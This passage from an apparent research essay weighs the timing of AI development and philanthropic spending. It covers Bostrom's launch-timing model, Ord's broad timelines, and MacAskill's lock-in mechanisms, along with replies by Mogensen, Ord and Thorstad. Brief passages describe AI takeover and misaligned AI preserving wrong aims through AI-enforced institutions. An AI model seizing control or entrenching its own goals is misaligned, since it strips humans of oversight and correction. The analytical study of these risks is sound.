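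Most of this comes from counting only people now alive. Each year 2.5% of them die of ordinary causes, so every year of delay means many deaths. For someone who cares mainly whether humanity has a future, the drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose, as an illustration, that this chance, *m*, is 0.1% a year. The best moment to launch is then when AI risk has fallen to *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*), or about 0.9%. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that takes 29 years instead of eight months.

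Extinction would be the clearest case of a permanent outcome, so an analysis that leaves out future generations omits the largest stake in the decision. Bostrom says at the start of the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for discussion that he had planned to analyse future generations too, but left them out to keep the paper from growing even longer. He says his results don't imply any particular policy.

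Some readers doubted that this warning would be enough. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the analysis ignores the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. The model has no term for consent, so changing its inputs would not answer someone who thinks a few companies have no right to impose a 19% risk of death on everybody.

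The argument for a late pause doesn't depend on the focus on living people. If safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, anyone who wants less risk should want time at that stage, and someone who cares about future generations would want more of it. The argument for hurrying towards that stage does depend on this focus, because the main benefit of hurrying is that more people now alive would live to see the launch.

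### Planning for several dates at once

All of these calculations need an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Well-informed experts disagree widely about this, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines, which give real weight to many dates, rather than short or long ones.

Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. His forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A plan that suits only the next term, the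 most likely one, would therefore have a 65% chance of being the wrong plan.

A calculation shows why a group should spread its effort. Suppose 100 people each prepare for one of these four periods, their work is useless in the other three, and four times as many people achieve twice as much. If all 100 prepare for the next presidential term, the expected result is 0.35 × √100, or 3.5. If they divide into four equal groups, it is 5.0. If they divide in proportion to the probabilities, it is 5.2, within about 1% of the best possible result. Real projects often help in more than one period, which reduces the advantage of spreading effort.

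Leverage changes how the group should divide its people between periods. Based on the probabilities alone, it would assign about 28 people to the current term. If their work would achieve 1.5 times as much in that period, because fewer others would be ready, it would assign 47. Ord also supports preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability would suggest. He thinks governments, academics and civil society prepare too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be preparing too little for later arrival.

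Different work makes sense if AI arrives later. Ord expects that by 2035 there could be different governments, leading companies and core technologies, and much stronger public feeling about AI. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians would lose much of its value, whereas a research field or a trained generation of specialists could keep growing. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

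One person can't divide a career into four equal parts, and Ord's advice is mainly about the combined effort of many people. Someone at a frontier developer can focus on the next two years while a student trains for the 2030s, even if both have the same timelines. What each person adds depends on which dates others are already preparing for, so the most likely date may not be the best one to prepare for.

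When planning how fast to spend, avoiding false certainty about when AGI will arrive matters much more than settling whether the chance of early arrival is 40% or 50%. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the spending model to compare a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, and then became nearly certain of the earlier one, could raise the chance of success by about 40% in relative terms by changing plans. The opposite correction could raise it by about 20%. A funder whose confidence shifted by less than 10 percentage points would gain almost nothing by changing plans.

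A plan should also change as time passes. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* recommends repeating the calculation before each donation, because new information arrives. Even without other news, the fact that transformative AI has not arrived yet changes the probabilities. On Kokotajlo's figures, if the current presidential term ends without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives during the next term rises from 35% to 49%.

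## Whether advanced AI could make outcomes permanent

Some people expect advanced AI to let whoever holds power at the time permanently set how society runs. Decisions made just before that point could matter enormously. Revising a plan every year would make little sense afterward, because later decisions could change almost nothing.

In a simple model, other people undo 20% of the surviving choices each year until the outcome becomes permanent. A choice made ten years before that point has an 11% chance of surviving until then, and a choice made one year before has an 80% chance. If leverage depended only on survival, it would rise more than sevenfold over those nine years, then drop to zero once the outcome was permanent.

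Crowding has the opposite effect, reducing the leverage of later work. If the number of people working on the problem grows by 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, the two effects cancel exactly. If it grows by 40% a year, roughly how fast the AI safety field grew between 2022 and 2025, a year of work done ten years before the cut-off has 2.8 times the leverage of a year of work done one year before the cut-off. So permanence would make leverage collapse after the cut-off, but leverage could peak well before then.

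### How AI could preserve a choice

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that preventing human extinction is not the only way to have effects that last, though many people think all other effects will fade over thousands of years. He looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, would last for much of civilisation's future, and would predictably make that future better or worse. He points out that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already believe in such effects. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the objection to a takeover has to be that this civilisation would be worse.

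He prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because rulers might be able to change a society but never want to, and the society could also keep changing in other ways. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, which country it was could still matter a thousand years later, even though its government might look quite different by then.

The first mechanism is an institution that AI enforces. A country or alliance that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build all military and police robots to obey it. It could store copies of the AI's weights in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries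 could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other had built its machines.

This would require extremely reliable alignment. In the charter experiments described earlier, small errors in later training were enough to override what the model had learned. A developer who can't prevent that can't make a constitution last for a million years. But failed alignment could also make an outcome permanent, because an AI with the wrong aims could preserve them by the same methods.

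Other mechanisms keep the same people or values in charge. Rulers have always died eventually, but medicine might stop ageing, and a digital mind would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies.

People might also choose the values of those who come after them. Children reject some of their parents' beliefs, but most new minds may one day be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator who could design loyal citizens would not need to spy on them. Even a free society could pass on its moral mistakes this way, if moral progress depends on new generations thinking differently. People could also fix their own values by modifying themselves. A believer might remove their own capacity for doubt, or choose to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying, and so never wish to reverse the choice.

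The remaining mechanisms remove outside causes of change. A single world power has no rivals to defeat it, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. A society that has already invented everything important faces no disruptive inventions. Space settlement could make the first division of property permanent, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The way people claimed the stars, whether by arriving first or by bidding at an auction, would then matter indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small probes to every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

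None of these alone would make an outcome permanent. An immortal ruler can still lose a war, and a state with a perfectly loyal population can be defeated by a rival with a new weapon. Permanence requires nearly all the usual causes of change to stop. That would be unlikely if the causes were independent, but advanced AI could weaken all of them.

### Short-term control that becomes long-term

Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. They might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

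Whether rulers could keep power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls from one stage to the next. If they have a 10% chance of failing in the first stage, and the chance halves at each later stage, they have an 81% chance of never failing. If the chance stays at 10% per stage, they are certain to fail eventually. But because each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, they would still have a 35% chance of getting through the first ten, which together last more than 10,000 years, longer than any government in history.

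Leverage could peak early, because the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill's essay suggests that people may already be able to start a process that leads to permanent outcomes. The founders of the United States might turn out to have done so, if American values go on to shape institutions that AI enforces. According to a remark quoted in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, John Adams expected American institutions to last for thousands of years. If he was right, some of the decisions with the most leverage over how AI turns out were made in the 1780s.

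### How much might become permanent this century

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering people.

An estimate of a third could mean different things for later generations. There might be a one-in-three chance that everything becomes permanent and a two-in-three chance that nothing does. Or it might be certain that a third of the variance will disappear, leaving them less influence but not none. In both cases, most of the expected variance remains in 2100, so MacAskill's own estimate doesn't imply that leverage will almost certainly fall to nothing.

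He is also cautious about the mechanisms, writing in a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* (2025), that he is "not very confident" such events will occur. Still, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three. Toby Ord finds it credible that self-improving AI could cause such an explosion but thinks it probably won't, according to an interview summary by Robert Wiblin. If progress is slower, the mechanisms might arrive one at a time, and people would have longer to respond to each.

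Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody has tested any of the proposed mechanisms for lock-in, and the longest-lived human institutions are poor evidence about minds that don't age.

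Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that people may also be able to influence whether and when lock-in happens. A ten-year delay would preserve the leverage of everyone who acts during those years, so it might be very valuable even to someone who has no idea which values should win.

### The case against living at the hinge of history

A few years earlier, MacAskill argued that people alive today are probably not living at the most influential time in history. He was answering the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill identified two views on which Parfit would be right.

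On the "time of perils" view, people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to handle it, and the danger will pass if they survive the next few centuries. This view also requires that people be able to reduce the danger now. On the "value lock-in" view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligent AI will soon determine the rest of history according to its own goals or those of whoever controls it. He notes that earlier moments could still be very influential on this view if they shaped the values of the people alive at lock-in.

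His first argument was that anyone's starting probability of being among the most influential people ever is tiny. He said that before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people at each as live on Earth, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

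Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome the low odds. A good medical trial might multiply the odds of a hypothesis by 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, reaching a 10% probability would take a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill thought informal arguments about AI fell far short of this. He also suspected bias, because current events are vivid and people who want action on a danger have a reason to exaggerate it.

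His second argument came from the historical trend. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. The same is probably true of someone in 1970, when scientists had not yet thought of nuclear winter and nobody could do much about risks from AI. If knowledge keeps improving, later people should be able to use resources better than we can.

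MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. Economic growth of 2% a year can't continue for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to produce 10^19 times the output of today's world economy. When growth is fast, people invent many things in a short time, so they are more likely to make the critical inventions then. But this applies to the next few centuries as well as this one, and does not show that anyone should act now instead of later.

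### Mogensen's reply on the starting odds

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread to the stars. Parfit, by contrast, described the hinge as a time when survival was in doubt. Under MacAskill's version, learning that we live at the hinge would be a reason to stop worrying about extinction.

Uncertainty about the size of the future population changes the starting probability a great deal. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will be later. The probability of being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. The first can be far larger because small values of *N* contribute the most to it. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700,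 or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

Ord proposed a different starting point in a comment on the 2019 version of MacAskill's argument. He assumed that a decisive event, such as extinction or permanent lock-in, was equally likely in any period if it had not happened before. He measured time in human lives, and about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. This makes the chance of such an event in the coming century 2.5% or 5%, depending on the exact formula.

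The table applies "decisive" evidence, which multiplies the odds by 100, to each starting point. The writers were assessing slightly different claims, about people, centuries or events, so only the large differences matter.

| Starting assumption | Probability before evidence | After "decisive" evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^16 |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
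| Mogensen, 10% chance that we are the last | 1 in 77,000 | 0.13% |
| Ord, lower figure | 2.5% | 72% |
| Ord, higher figure | 5% | 84% |

Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it supports the hinge claim less than the size of the correction suggests. His 1 in 77,000 comes entirely from futures in which humanity ends with us, where we rank highly because there are so few others to compare us with. His result doesn't make it more likely that we will decide the fate of a vast civilisation. MacAskill had already added a note to the 2019 post in March 2020, limiting his argument to the claim that both the present is the most influential time and an enormous future lies ahead.

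The reply does expose a weakness in using the starting odds to dismiss a danger. If people today face a preventable 10% risk of extinction, and little risk afterwards, then they are extraordinarily influential even in the futures where they survive. Under MacAskill's starting odds, such a risk would therefore be almost impossible, before considering any evidence about weapons or AI systems. Ord makes a similar complaint, that the method "proves too much". MacAskill had already pointed out faults in Ord's own method. Its result depends heavily on where one starts counting, and it would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he would use it only for events that rule out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. That reply seems fair for extinction and lock-in. The choice of starting odds can justify suspicion, but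 the judgement has to rest mostly on evidence about the technology.

Mogensen also doubts the argument from history. If the good people can do by spending directly has risen over time, the good they can do by investing may have risen just as fast, so the first trend alone doesn't show which is better today.

### Why the danger has to be temporary

A higher risk of catastrophe does not always make safety work more valuable, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. In his simplest model, each century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, and of 999 centuries at 0.1%.

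Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, however high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the extra lives saved in the first case face a much more dangerous future. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk starts at 20% as when it starts at 2%. In the first section's formula, the later danger lowers the chance that the work lasts.

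The result changes if the danger is temporary. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value. It assumes a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
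| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He finds that those who hope humanity will grow wiser offer little detail, and he questions an economic argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety. He says that settling space would protect people from asteroids, but that a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

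Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every risk. Such an authority would closely resemble MacAskill's AI-enforced institutions, so the stability that would make preventing a catastrophe so valuable could also preserve a tyranny. If no such stability is possible, Thorstad's objection is strong, and today's safety work protects fewer future people than its supporters often assume. It would still protect people alive now, which may be reason enough to do it.

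### What changed MacAskill's mind

MacAskill first denied that we are probably among the most influential people ever, and later estimated that this century will settle about a third of what is uncertain about the future. Both positions can be true if later centuries settle more, or if people today know too little to use their influence well.

They do conflict over the evidence. In the earlier chapter, he called it "astonishing" to claim that almost everything of importance would be decided in a few decades around now, and suggested that growth might slow and leave people mostly on Earth for thousands of years. By 2025, he thought AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reason in detail about how a particular change works had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who expect broad trends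 to continue. He also argued that AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, which makes the next five to ten years unusual.

He admits the test was informal, and that forecasters with the best general records mostly don't share his views. A few successes chosen afterwards are weak evidence. The growth of automated research since that interview supports his expectation of fast progress, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a political system permanent.

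An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose new knowledge doubles what a given sum can achieve every 50 years, and there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome becomes permanent before someone spends the money.

| When someone spends the money | Gain from knowledge | Expected value compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| In 75 years | 2.8 times | 1.9 |
| In 10 years, learning at the old speed | 1.15 times | 0.8 |
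| In 10 years, after a century's worth of learning | 4 times | 2.7 |

So the argument from history holds if lock-in is distant, but fails if it is near, unless people also learn much faster. MacAskill's recent advice to save money for the intelligence explosion is a bet on something like the last row. But he also told 80,000 Hours that human decision-making and institutions won't speed up to match technology. If he is right, donors might have far more knowledge available in ten years but too little time to use it.

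### The leverage of a generation and of one person in it

One generation can determine the future even if most of its members have no say in it. MacAskill's 2019 post quotes a passage from *The Abolition of Man* in which C. S. Lewis imagines "one dominant age" that gains the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Lewis adds that "a minority smaller still" within that age would hold the power.

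Even if this generation is the most influential there will ever be, a random person among the 8 billion alive has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the million most influential. Influence becomes more unequal when fewer people make the decisions. If 1,000 people settle a question on which all 8 billion would otherwise have had an equal say, each of them has 8 million times as much influence as before, and everyone else has none. Most of MacAskill's mechanisms would favour whoever controls the strongest AI systems, and a small number of people already decide whether to release leading American models.

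The best time to act can therefore differ for a whole generation and for one person in it. The generation may have the most influence in the last years before an outcome becomes permanent, but someone outside the small group in charge may have the most influence earlier, before it is settled who will be in that group and what limits they will accept.
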